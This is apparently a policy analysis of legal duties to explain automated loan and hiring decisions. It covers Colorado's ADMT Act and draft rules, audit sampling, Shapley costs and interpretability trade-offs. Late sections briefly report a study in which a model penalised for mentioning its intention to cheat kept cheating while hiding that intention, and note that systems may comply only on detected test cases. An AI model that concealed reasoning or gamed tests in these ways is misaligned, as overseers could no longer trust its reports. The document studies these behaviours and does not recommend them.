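Tests like these protect applicants only if a law requires someone to run them and attaches a consequence to the result. Any duty to give reasons has seven parts: the trigger, the people who owe and receive the explanation, the content, the form, the required accuracy, the evidence to be kept, and the consequence of failure. A gap in one part can make the others useless. If a law requires accurate reasons but no records, nobody can later check whether a letter was accurate.

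Colorado has spelled out these parts in unusual detail. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the Automated Decision-Making Technology (ADMT) Act (SB 26-189), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general must supply the details through rules. A first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, came out in August 2026, and a revised interim draft followed on 6 October.

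| Part | Colorado's act and August draft | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a system "materially influences" a decision that turns out badly for the person | records of how staff used the output |
| Who explains to whom | the deployer to the person; the developer gives the deployer documentation | the notice and the documentation |
| Content | the decision, the system's role and the specific principal reasons | the notice |
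| Form | written, in plain language, within 30 days, in at least 12-point type if posted | the notice and its date |
| Accuracy | the notice must describe the role and the reasons accurately | no method given |
| Evidence | records that demonstrate compliance, kept for at least three years | the records, but the draft lists no tests of the reasons |
| Consequence | a violation is a deceptive trade practice, which the attorney general can pursue | – |

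An inspector could easily check the form of a notice, such as when it was sent and the size of its print. It is much harder to check whether a notice was required and whether it is accurate, because both depend on what caused the decision.

### When the duty applies

Under the act, a system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test is easy to apply when the system decides alone. But when a loan officer sees a score and then refuses the loan, someone has to establish whether the officer would have refused anyway.

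The August draft offered two alternative definitions for comment. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both presume material influence if, for example, the system scores a person, the decision-maker looks at the score, and the decision is consistent with it, but both let the deployer rebut the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that the October draft chose one of the definitions and kept a similar presumption. A deployer can rebut it by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

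Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also applies when an officer independently reaches the same conclusion as the system. This is true, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the deployer has the records. The lender could also run an experiment in which its officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they refuse 30% of these and 45% of the applications where they see the score, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the score influences their decisions.

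The October draft also accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs" as a ground for rebuttal, and Crenshaw wants the rules to exclude tools that only apply preset thresholds. The hypothetical lender's rule consists entirely of such thresholds, so the lender might avoid a duty it could meet in two sentences, while a lender using a neural network would have to comply. Applicants refused by a simple rule need to know the reasons just as much, and those reasons cost the least to provide.

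### What the notice has to contain

The August draft borrows Regulation B's duty to state specific principal reasons, including its ban on simply citing internal standards. It also adds several duties that Regulation B does not spell out.

If a principal reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer would have to write that it rejected an applicant because a system inferred the applicant's socioeconomic status from their employment history and location. If a reason rests on a score, the notice must disclose the score and the data behind it. A landlord might have to tell a tenant that the deposit is two months' rent because the tenant scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score.

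The notice must also disclose any *automatic-denial factor*, which is personal data that led to refusal under the deployer's standards without further weighing. The draft's examples include a credit score of 580 and a felony conviction from three years earlier.

Most loan refusals would not need such a notice, because a lender that sends the federal notice within 30 days only has to add information about the system and the applicant's rights. If the invented lender had to follow the full rule, its applicant's debt would clearly be an automatic-denial factor, but short tenure and low income lead to refusal only together. The draft refers to "any Personal Data" that resulted in automatic denial, which could include a combination, but all its examples are single facts, so a lender might disclose only the debt. Drafters could avoid this by requiring the deployer to disclose every set of facts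 that was enough for refusal.

The draft also requires little specificity. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient statement of reasons, and even "health condition information". Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that naming a category of data does not explain why it counted against someone. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, whereas one told that the file shows four months of relevant experience, against a criterion of twelve, can check the file and question the criterion.

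For the loan, the equivalent is "8 months in your job, when we require 12 unless you earn at least €3,000 a month". A rule could require each reason to state the fact, the value on file and the criterion. An inspector could then check the value against the file and rerun the decision with the criterion met. If a neural network has no fixed criterion, the deployer could instead report the nearest value that would change the outcome, along with the facts it held constant.

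Crenshaw's account of the October draft shows where the two sides still disagree about content. Deployers would have to name each source of the data, including a data broker's own sources, and give people their final score on request. People can correct false data but not the score, so the tenant could challenge the rental history but not the score of 82.

### Explaining as a condition of use

Two clauses in the August draft do more than require a notice. A deployer is not in compliance if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data. It also fails to comply if it is "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" why the system influenced the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that an employer cannot use a tool for decisions in Colorado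 if the vendor cannot supply the principal reasons behind an individual output.

The federal circulars that the CFPB withdrew in 2025 had a similar effect for credit, but these clauses would be binding and would cover far more kinds of decision. The clauses would also give buyers a reason to demand explanations from developers. Under the draft, a deployer has to pass on only the technical information that the developer has supplied, but it has no similar excuse for failing to give reasons. The draft also states only that developers "should" provide instructions for finding the primary factors behind an output, where appropriate, so an employer with a secretive vendor carries most of the risk.

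The clauses would be hard to enforce as written. A deployer that prints the three largest SHAP values in every letter will believe it can explain its decisions accurately, and the draft gives the attorney general no way to prove that it can't. The deployer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. The final rules may not include the two clauses.

Until 2030, if a problem seems fixable, the attorney general must give the alleged violator 60 days to fix it before suing. The act also creates no new right for individuals to sue. A deployer that never tests its letters may therefore lose little by correcting them only after someone complains.

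### Whether anyone will enforce it soon

The attorney general's office held its hearing on the proposed rules on 26 October. Business groups asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups argued that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility. The office appears not to have issued a final version by early December, although the attorney general must adopt one by 1 January.

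A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the 2024 law on constitutional grounds in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to a pause. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that, according to the joint motion, the attorney general did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rulemaking was over.

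The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to request a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the state may not penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request. The court issued its order before the new act, but set xAI's deadline with a possible replacement law in mind. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the attorney general adopts the rules in late December, xAI will have until late January 2027 to file, and the court will then need time to decide.

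Even after that, the office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to the cover letter that Crenshaw quotes. A lender that sends out wrong reasons in good faith commits a violation that is neither egregious nor intentional, so the accuracy clauses may go untested for some time.

### California's narrower rules

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but apply to fewer systems. In *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states' rules. California's cover only businesses above certain sizes and decisions made without human involvement. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change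 the decision.

Where California's rules apply, people can ask how the system processed their information to produce the output, including the system's parameters, and how the business used that output. This could reveal more than a list of principal reasons, especially for a scorecard, whose parameters are its points, but an applicant would learn nothing from the parameters of a neural network. California also generally requires the business to offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human, so people there depend less on the explanation. In Colorado, a person who gets a bad outcome receives the notice without having to ask for it.

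### Measures for the missing definitions

Colorado's draft requires notices to be accurate without defining a measure of accuracy, a test method or a tolerated error rate. The European and federal duties are no more precise. Read literally, the draft makes any inaccurate notice a violation. That standard would be reasonable for a scorecard, but no deployer of a neural network could show that it had complied, so enforcement would depend on which errors the attorney general chose to pursue.

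Drafters could fill these gaps, and some smaller ones, with measures that already exist in research or are easy to construct:

| Undefined term | Candidate measure | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | the stated facts alone still lead to refusal, replacing all of them reverses it, and each one can change some outcome | the stored application and the exact version of the model, in a form that runs |
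| test method | a published procedure that fixes the replacement values, the number of reruns and who judges the results | a test log that the regulator can reproduce |
| tolerated error rate | a maximum share of unfaithful notices, at a stated confidence level | a random sample from a complete list of refusals |
| specific | each reason gives the fact, the value on file and the criterion | the notice and the applicant's file |
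| understandable | the share of readers who choose a change that leads to approval | tests on readers who resemble the applicants |
| material influence | the difference between staff decisions with and without the output | a random set of cases decided without it |

The details of the procedure can determine who passes the test. Suppose the invented lender lists all three facts in its letter, and the test replaces them with better ones to see whether the lender reverses its refusal. If the test lowers the debt only from €25,000 to €22,000, the lender still refuses, and the letter fails even though it is completely accurate. The regulator could prevent this by taking the replacement values from an applicant whom the lender accepted. For a language model that gives different answers to the same application, the procedure must also state how far the refusal rate has to fall, and over how many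 runs, to count as a reversal.

The evidence requirement is the one to settle first, because evidence that wasn't kept can't be added later. If a lender retrains its model every month and deletes the old versions, nobody can measure the accuracy of last year's letters. Colorado's August draft requires the records of a human review to show who the reviewer was, what evidence they had, when they looked at it and why they decided as they did. It could require equally specific records for the reasons, including the input, the model version, the explanation method with its settings, and the result of any test.

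### Auditing a sample of letters

A tolerated error rate needs a sampling plan, because testing every letter may cost too much. The earlier calculation, in which 300 clean letters supported a limit of about 1%, covers only samples without failures. An auditor who finds k unfaithful rationales among n can calculate the upper limit p, also with 95% confidence, from

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

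The left side is the chance of finding k or fewer if the true rate is p. The auditor looks for the rate at which so good a result would occur only 5% of the time. Each failure raises the limit, or the number of letters needed to support the same claim:

| Unfaithful rationales found | Upper limit on the true rate in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
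| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

A rule that required 300 letters without a failure would cost little to apply but would often fail good lenders. If 0.5% of a lender's letters are unfaithful, half the tolerated rate, the lender has a 78% chance of at least one failure in the sample (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Testing 773 letters and allowing three failures gives applicants the same protection and raises this lender's chance of passing from 22% to about 46%. The sample size and the number of failures allowed have to be fixed before the test starts, because a lender that can keep adding letters until it passes will pass more often than the 95% confidence level implies.

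The calculation so far assumes that the test recognises every unfaithful rationale. If it catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.2% instead of 1%, and if it catches half, the limit is 2%. A test can also raise false alarms. If q is the share of letters it flags, s the share of unfaithful letters it catches and f the share of faithful letters it wrongly flags, then the true rate is

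$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the test flags 9 of the 300 letters, or 3%, and is known to catch 80% of unfaithful letters and wrongly flag 2% of faithful ones. The best estimate of the share of unfaithful letters is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 1.3%. But with nine flags in 300, the true flag rate could be as high as 5.2%, which puts the upper limit on that share at about 4.1%. Checking the nine flagged letters by hand would remove most of the false alarms and give a far more useful answer.

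An auditor can plant errors to measure how many the test catches. Suppose the auditor writes 100 letters with reasons known to be false and the test catches 90. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the test catches at least 84% of such errors. If the test also finds no errors in a sample of 300 real letters, the auditor can be at least 90% confident that no more than about 1.2% of letters give false reasons. For a neural network, though, the easiest errors to plant are crude ones, such as citing a postcode the model never received. A test that catches those may still miss a letter that leaves out one of two real reasons.

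Explanations can also be bad for one group even when the overall failure rate is low. If only 30 of the 300 applicants are self-employed, finding no failures among them shows only that their failure rate is below 9.5%. A rule meant to protect such groups has to set a sample size for each one.

### Choosing what the regulator sees

A regulator can never take in a whole complex model, so the law has to decide which summary of it to demand. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this choice as a game between a regulator and a lender whose interests partly conflict. The regulator might care more about racial disparities than the lender does, for example. In simplified notation, the lender chooses its model f to solve

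$$\max_{f}\;U_L(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad e(f)\in A$$

U_L is the lender's benefit. The explanation e(f) summarizes the model f in a few numbers, and A is the set of explanations that the regulator accepts. The regulator first chooses e and A, knowing that the lender will then choose the model that benefits it most within those limits.

A regulator can permit only models so simple that the explanation describes them completely. The lender can then hide nothing, but everyone loses the better predictions of complex models. Blattner and colleagues show that this is inefficient if the lender's and regulator's interests are not too far apart and complex models predict sufficiently better. If the regulator allows complex models, requiring a summary of their average behaviour, which standard explanation tools provide, is generally a poor choice, because the lender can satisfy the requirement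 and adjust whatever the summary leaves out. A summary that targets the point where their interests conflict works better. In an application to consumer lending, complex models regulated this way did better than simple transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards.

Suppose a regulator can ask for three numbers about a lender's model. It asks for the three largest average attributions, which are for debt, tenure and income. The lender also refuses some people because of their postcode, but postcode changes only 2% of decisions and is never among the top three. If the regulator had used one of its three requests to ask how often changing only the postcode changes the decision, it would have found the problem.

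The model concerns summaries sent to a regulator, not letters to applicants, and assumes that the regulator knows where the interests conflict and can compute the summary correctly. Its main lesson still applies to audits. A lender has little reason to lie about a refusal caused by debt, but a strong reason to lie if the real cause is illegal or embarrassing. An auditor could therefore first search for refusals that reverse when only the applicant's ethnicity or postcode changes, and test the letters in those cases most heavily. Those letters would not be a random sample, so the auditor would need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

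### What technical standards offer

Lawmakers often leave technical details to standards bodies. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2021, says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, says that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. Legal duties to explain usually include nothing like this fourth principle. It would support a rule that a lender must pass an application to a human if the lender cannot produce a rationale that passes the test.

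NIST's principles separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A law should do the same, because a lender can give a perfectly accurate explanation of a mistaken loan refusal. But the principles do not set a minimum accuracy for either.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods suit those aims over the life of a system. A developer can use it to choose a method, but it gives guidance without setting thresholds, so an inspector could not use it to find that a letter fails to comply.

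The scores that Sovrano and colleagues published in April 2026 come closer to a measure because they rate explanation methods against requirements drawn from the AI Act. A law that approved every method with a score of 4 or more would still be a mistake, because whether a letter is faithful also depends on the model, the baseline and how the lender turns numbers into sentences.

A future standard could be more useful if it specified the replacement values, reruns and sample sizes for a test. The law could then refer to the standard, which engineers could update without new legislation.

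### Meeting the measure without serving its purpose

Once a measure decides whether a company may use its system, the company has a reason to look for the easiest way to improve its score. Often it is easier to avoid the duty altogether. In California, a business can escape the rules by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer must have real authority and analyse the output, but an official cannot easily tell from the paperwork whether a reviewer is thoughtful or approves everything. The share of outputs that reviewers override is weak evidence, because reviewers of a good system have little to override. A better test would be to slip some deliberately wrong outputs into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

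Another easy strategy is to list every fact in the file, so that the letter includes all the real reasons. But if a letter lists ten facts and only three mattered, only 30% of the list is relevant. A rule should therefore score both the share of the real reasons that a letter includes and the share of the listed reasons that are real. Lenders can raise the first score by listing more facts or the second by listing fewer, but they have to know the real reasons to raise both.

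A lender could also run several explanation methods and send whichever result sounds most respectable, since SHAP, LIME and different baselines often give different answers. To prevent this, the rule should require the deployer to record its method and settings before it makes the decisions, and to apply them to every applicant until it registers a change.

The result of a test can depend on who runs it. A lender that selects its own sample can leave out cases likely to fail, and one that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer little else. A system may also detect artificial test cases and comply only on those. A regulator could reduce these risks by requiring a complete log of decisions, drawing the sample itself after the period has closed, and changing some of the tests each year. It would also need to run the stored model on altered copies of real applications instead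 of artificial ones. Trade secrecy does not prevent this if the regulator sees the model and the applicant does not.

Accuracy scores also fail to detect letters that are true but useless as advice. The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome the law is meant to produce. A regulator could take the sampled letters, change each application exactly as its letter implies, rerun the decisions and count the approvals. Vague letters would fail because they imply no particular change, and padded letters would fail because nobody could tell which change to make. Letters to applicants who cannot succeed whatever they do should pass if they state this correctly.

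## What rationales cost in computation and accuracy

Staff of the FCA and the Bank of England warned in 2019 that explanations come "at a price", either lower accuracy or extra work for the firm. Much of that work is computation, which can cost anywhere from a fraction of a cent per letter to more than any lender could pay, depending on the method.

### Exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every possible set of facts. The invented lender's three facts form eight sets, but 20 facts form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If one run of the model takes 10 microseconds, explaining one refusal takes about 10 seconds. Comparing the applicant with 100 people instead of one raises that to over 17 minutes. A model with 87 facts would require about 1.5 × 10²⁶ runs, which would take nearly five billion years at a billion runs per second.

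Some models allow shortcuts in computing Shapley values. In a linear score, each fact's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. A decision tree with 16 end points has at most 16 different outputs, so a program can work through the end points instead of a million combinations. When a model adds up the outputs of many trees, the program can compute each tree's Shapley values separately and add them up. Tree SHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, uses this structure.

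Nobody has found such a shortcut for neural networks in general. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is at least NP-hard for several common kinds of network, even if the baseline is a single person. A fast method for it would therefore also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a similar result for logistic regression, even though people can read that kind of model directly.

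| What the lender explains | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| a linear score | fast |
| the output of one decision tree | fast |
| a score that adds up many trees | fast |
| a yes-or-no decision by many trees | hard |
| the probability from a logistic regression, compared with a population average | hard |
| the output of a neural network | hard |

A lender can often avoid the hard cases by explaining a different output. In logistic regression, the difficulty comes only from converting the score into a probability, so the lender can explain the score instead. It can likewise explain the total from its trees instead of the final yes or no. But attributions for a score can differ from attributions for the decision, as the invented lender's penalty points showed, so the letter should make clear which it explains.

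A Shapley calculation normally creates unrealistic mixtures of people, and avoiding them also takes more computation. A stricter version fills in the missing facts only from people who match the applicant on the other facts. Marzouk and colleagues' overview lists this version as computationally hard even for a single decision tree, if the comparison uses a real dataset.

A search for a counterfactual explanation can take much less computation. With 20 facts and one alternative value for each, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes. Trying all 210 would find the two pairs that reverse the invented refusal. It would find no explanation for a refusal that could be reversed only by changing three or more facts.

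### The error from sampling

Lenders can estimate Shapley values by replacing the facts in a random selection of orders instead of every order. For the refused applicant, debt triggers the refusal in two thirds of all orders. With m random orders, the 95% margin of error for debt is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}{m}}$$

With 100 orders the margin is 0.09, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.57 and 0.76. Reducing the margin to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders.

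The number of orders needed for a given margin of error does not have to grow with the number of facts. If the output is a probability and changing a fact can only push it in one direction, about 9,600 orders are enough to estimate that fact's value to within 1 percentage point. Each order takes one run for every fact except the last, or about 182,000 runs in total for 20 facts and 826,000 for 87. Sampling therefore makes an estimate practical when the exact calculation is impossible. The popular program KernelSHAP uses a different approximation, which, as Marzouk and colleagues point out, has no formal guarantees.

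A small error can still change which reasons appear in a letter. Tenure and income have the same Shapley value in the loan example, but a program that sampled 100 orders would give them different values about 93% of the time. If the letter had room for only two reasons, chance would decide whether the applicant read about tenure or income, and running the program again could reverse the choice. The lender should therefore store the random seed, the number that lets a program repeat the same "random" choices, and treat reasons within the margin of error as tied.

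Interpretable models avoid the computation needed for post hoc explanations, but they can take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found significantly longer training times for methods that search for an especially compact model. They call this an "interpretability tax". The extra computation occurs each time a lender trains the model, whereas post hoc explanations require computation for every letter.

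### What a language model's reasons cost

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and charge more for text the model writes, including its reasoning, than for text it reads. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Prices vary by model and change often.

Suppose a loan application is 3,000 tokens long, the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides, and the refusal letter takes 300 tokens. To test the letter, the lender tries all eight combinations of the three facts and runs each one ten times, because the model's answers vary:

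| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding, with reasoning | 3,000 | 2,000 | $0.039 |
| Writing the letter in the same reply | 0 | 300 | $0.0045 |
| Writing the letter later, from the application and the reasoning | 5,000 | 300 | $0.0195 |
| Testing the letter with 80 new decisions | 240,000 | 160,000 | $3.12 |

The letter costs less than half a cent, and the test costs about 700 times as much. The lender can't save money by turning off the reasoning during the test, because it would then be testing a different decision process. Trying every combination of 20 facts, ten times each, would cost about $409,000 for one applicant.

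Removing one word at a time is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues used this method to measure how stable explanations are, and needed one run for the original text and another for each word. For a 2,250-word application, that would cost about $88 if the model reasoned on every run. Removing each of its 30 paragraphs in turn would cost about $1.21, but would only identify which paragraph mattered.

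Zhang and colleagues consider their method too demanding in computation for routine explanations and better suited to audits or to tests before deployment. They report that it takes 64 times as much computation for language models with 7 or 8 billion weights as for BERT, the older classifier, and 636 times as much for a model with 70 billion. These multiples closely match the models' relative sizes, so they are probably estimates rather than measurements.

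### Explaining every refusal or only on request

Suppose the lender refuses 30,000 people a year and 5% of them ask for reasons. At the prices above, its yearly costs would be:

| Policy | Number of letters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write a letter for every refusal | 30,000 | $135 |
| Write a letter only on request | 1,500 | $29 |
| Test every letter | 30,000 | $93,600 |
| Test only the requested letters | 1,500 | $4,680 |
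| Test a random sample | 773 | $2,412 |

The cost of generating reasons is therefore a poor argument for giving them only on request. If the model writes the reasons while it decides, explaining all 30,000 refusals costs only about $106 more than explaining 1,500 later. A lender that waits for requests also has to keep the application and the reasoning, and its supplier may withdraw the model in the meantime.

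Testing a random sample of 773 letters and finding at most three failures would support the 1% limit on unfaithful letters calculated earlier. Testing the requested letters costs more and can't replace the sample, because people who request letters may have unusual cases. A lender could test a random sample every year and also test any letter that an applicant disputes, which would cost little at $3.12 per letter.

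A lender that decides with a scorecard avoids most of the extra computation and loss of accuracy, because it uses a language model only to word the letter. This costs half a cent, and an ordinary program can check the result.

### How much accuracy do lenders give up?

The usual measure in credit scoring is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to one who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

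*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a report from the American research organisation FinRegLab, compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosted tree method. It used the credit records of people who opened accounts in 2018 and 2019, and held back about 108,000 accounts for testing. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8653, and XGBoost's was 0.0178 higher. This means that, given 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about 178 more pairs than logistic regression would.

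They then simulated lenders that refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above a cut-off:

| Highest risk accepted | Applicants approved: logistic regression | Applicants approved: XGBoost | Defaulters approved: logistic regression | Defaulters approved: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.18% | 67.66% | 12.40% | 11.23% |
| 5% | 74.88% | 76.00% | 22.03% | 18.88% |
| 7% | 81.01% | 81.18% | 31.84% | 27.15% |

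With the 3% cut-off, a lender using XGBoost would approve about 250 more people out of every 10,000 than one using logistic regression, and still lend to fewer who went on to default. Approvals rose mainly among people with past serious payment problems. XGBoost approved 13.10% of those with recent problems, compared with 8.54% for logistic regression, and 54.59% of those with older ones, compared with 48.15%. If a law pushed lenders towards the simpler model for the sake of better explanations, some of these people would be refused loans.

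This comparison probably overstates how much accuracy lenders lose when they must explain their decisions. Zhao and Cochran did not limit the number of inputs XGBoost could use, as banks often do, or restrict the model in other ways to make it easier to explain. They also did not test any of the newer interpretable models. Two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, funded the study, and its data did not include people whom every lender had refused.

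Other studies find gaps of different sizes. A 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and others found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). When Melsom and de Lange (2022) replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, the AUC rose by only 1%, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 19% on the same data. The second measure reflects the share of people flagged by a model who go on to default and the share of defaulters it flags. A lender can therefore make the accuracy lost by using a simple model look small or large by choosing the measure.

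Even small gains can be valuable to a bank. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites work by Alonso and Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, which suggests that machine learning could reduce the capital a bank has to hold by 12.4% to 17%.

Schwartz and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their own experiment. They trained models on loans made up to July 2015 through the American platform Lending Club and tested them on later loans. Besides logistic regression and XGBoost, they tried an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the values read from each curve. The curves can bend, so an EBM can represent a risk that falls with income up to €4,000 and then rises, which a logistic regression with one fixed weight for income cannot.

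The EBM had the highest AUC at 0.6744, followed by XGBoost at 0.6687 and logistic regression at 0.6653. Schwartz and colleagues also found that using more than ten of the 87 facts barely improved the results. Adding nine combinations of two facts to the EBM improved the F1 score, another accuracy measure, by at most 0.4%. One of these combinations made no financial sense, since it associated small loans and high salaries with more defaults.

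The models were not tuned extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have come out ahead. Still, the result shows why a comparison with logistic regression alone can mislead. A lender that wants readable reasons can choose among several interpretable models, and some are more accurate than the logistic regression it has used for decades.

### Why the answer depends on the data

Models that add up separate contributions cannot represent every pattern. Suppose that people who have just changed jobs are a bad risk, and so are people who have just moved house, but people who have done both are a good risk because they moved for the job. A scorecard that adds penalty points cannot represent this, because if each fact alone earns enough points for a refusal, the two together earn even more.

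The lender can fix this scorecard by adding an entry for the combination. With 20 facts there are only 190 pairs, and usually few of them matter. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has over a billion pairs, and a single pixel means nothing to a reader. This is why interpretable models can compete on tables of data but usually not on images. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

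Text is also difficult, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Kenny and Shah's accident-claims model lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy when it had to base its decisions on eight human-defined concepts, a much larger loss than those reported in most of the credit studies.

The amount of data matters too. The error of a trained model has two parts:

$$R(\hat f)=\underbrace{\min_{f\in F}R(f)}_{\text{best allowed model}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-\min_{f\in F}R(f)}_{\text{cost of limited data}}$$

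A lending model's error on new applicants has two parts. The first is the error of the best model the lender allows, and the second is the extra error that arises when training finds a worse one. Allowing only interpretable models can raise the first part, because the most accurate model may not be interpretable. It often lowers the second, because with fewer models to choose from, training is less likely to fit coincidences in the data. Requiring interpretability can therefore reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows how each of these cases can arise.

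Experiments outside credit also give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which complex ensembles were more accurate by a limited amount. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. In that study, interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, so a lender could give up accuracy without getting clearer letters.

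A lender can't easily predict which interpretable model will suit it. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to choose between two classes, such as default and repayment, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data did not help predict which would perform best. They did not test complex models, so they did not measure the accuracy gap between those and interpretable ones. A practical approach is to train several models of both kinds on the lender's own records and compare them, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends. A lender that claims it needs a neural network should be able to produce this comparison.

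### The price of readable reasoning

For language models, the equivalent question is whether training them to write reasoning that people can follow makes them worse at a task. In 2024 Kirchner and others at OpenAI tested this on primary-school mathematics problems. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Sometimes the prover had to write convincing wrong solutions instead, which forced the verifier to improve.

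Training the prover only to get the right answer produced the highest accuracy, but people found its solutions harder to check. Training it to make its solutions easy to check as well kept them almost as readable as before, but achieved only about half the accuracy gain. That is a substantial loss, although the result comes from one kind of problem and models that are now old.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a smaller trade-off in 2025. During training, its R1 model tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

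Developers can also use more computation instead of accepting lower accuracy. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that longer reasoning generally made it easier for a monitor to predict a model's behaviour. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would give similar results and be easier to monitor. The extra reasoning makes each answer more expensive. If the invented lender's model wrote 6,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,000, a decision would cost $0.099 instead of $0.039 at the same prices.

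Another OpenAI study from 2025 suggests that developers may have to give up some kinds of training. When the researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. They suggested not putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning, even if the model then behaves less well. A lender that trains a model to write more respectable reasons could similarly end up with letters that look better but are less faithful to how the model reached its decisions.

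None of these experiments involved loans. Many loan decisions need little reasoning, so the loss of accuracy could be small.

### Which costs will fall

If computing prices fell by 90%, the test with 80 runs would cost 31 cents instead of $3.12. Testing is rarely urgent, so lenders can already save money by using batch processing, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering at half price in 2025. However, if a cheaper model wrote ten times as much reasoning, most of the saving from its lower price would disappear.

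Cheaper computing helps much less with methods that try every combination of facts. If prices fell by 90%, a lender could include only three more facts for the same money, because each added fact doubles the work. A lender using random orders could sample ten times as many, but this would reduce the sampling error only by a factor of about three. Better algorithms may help with particular kinds of model, as Tree SHAP did, but the hardness results make a fast, exact method for every neural network unlikely.

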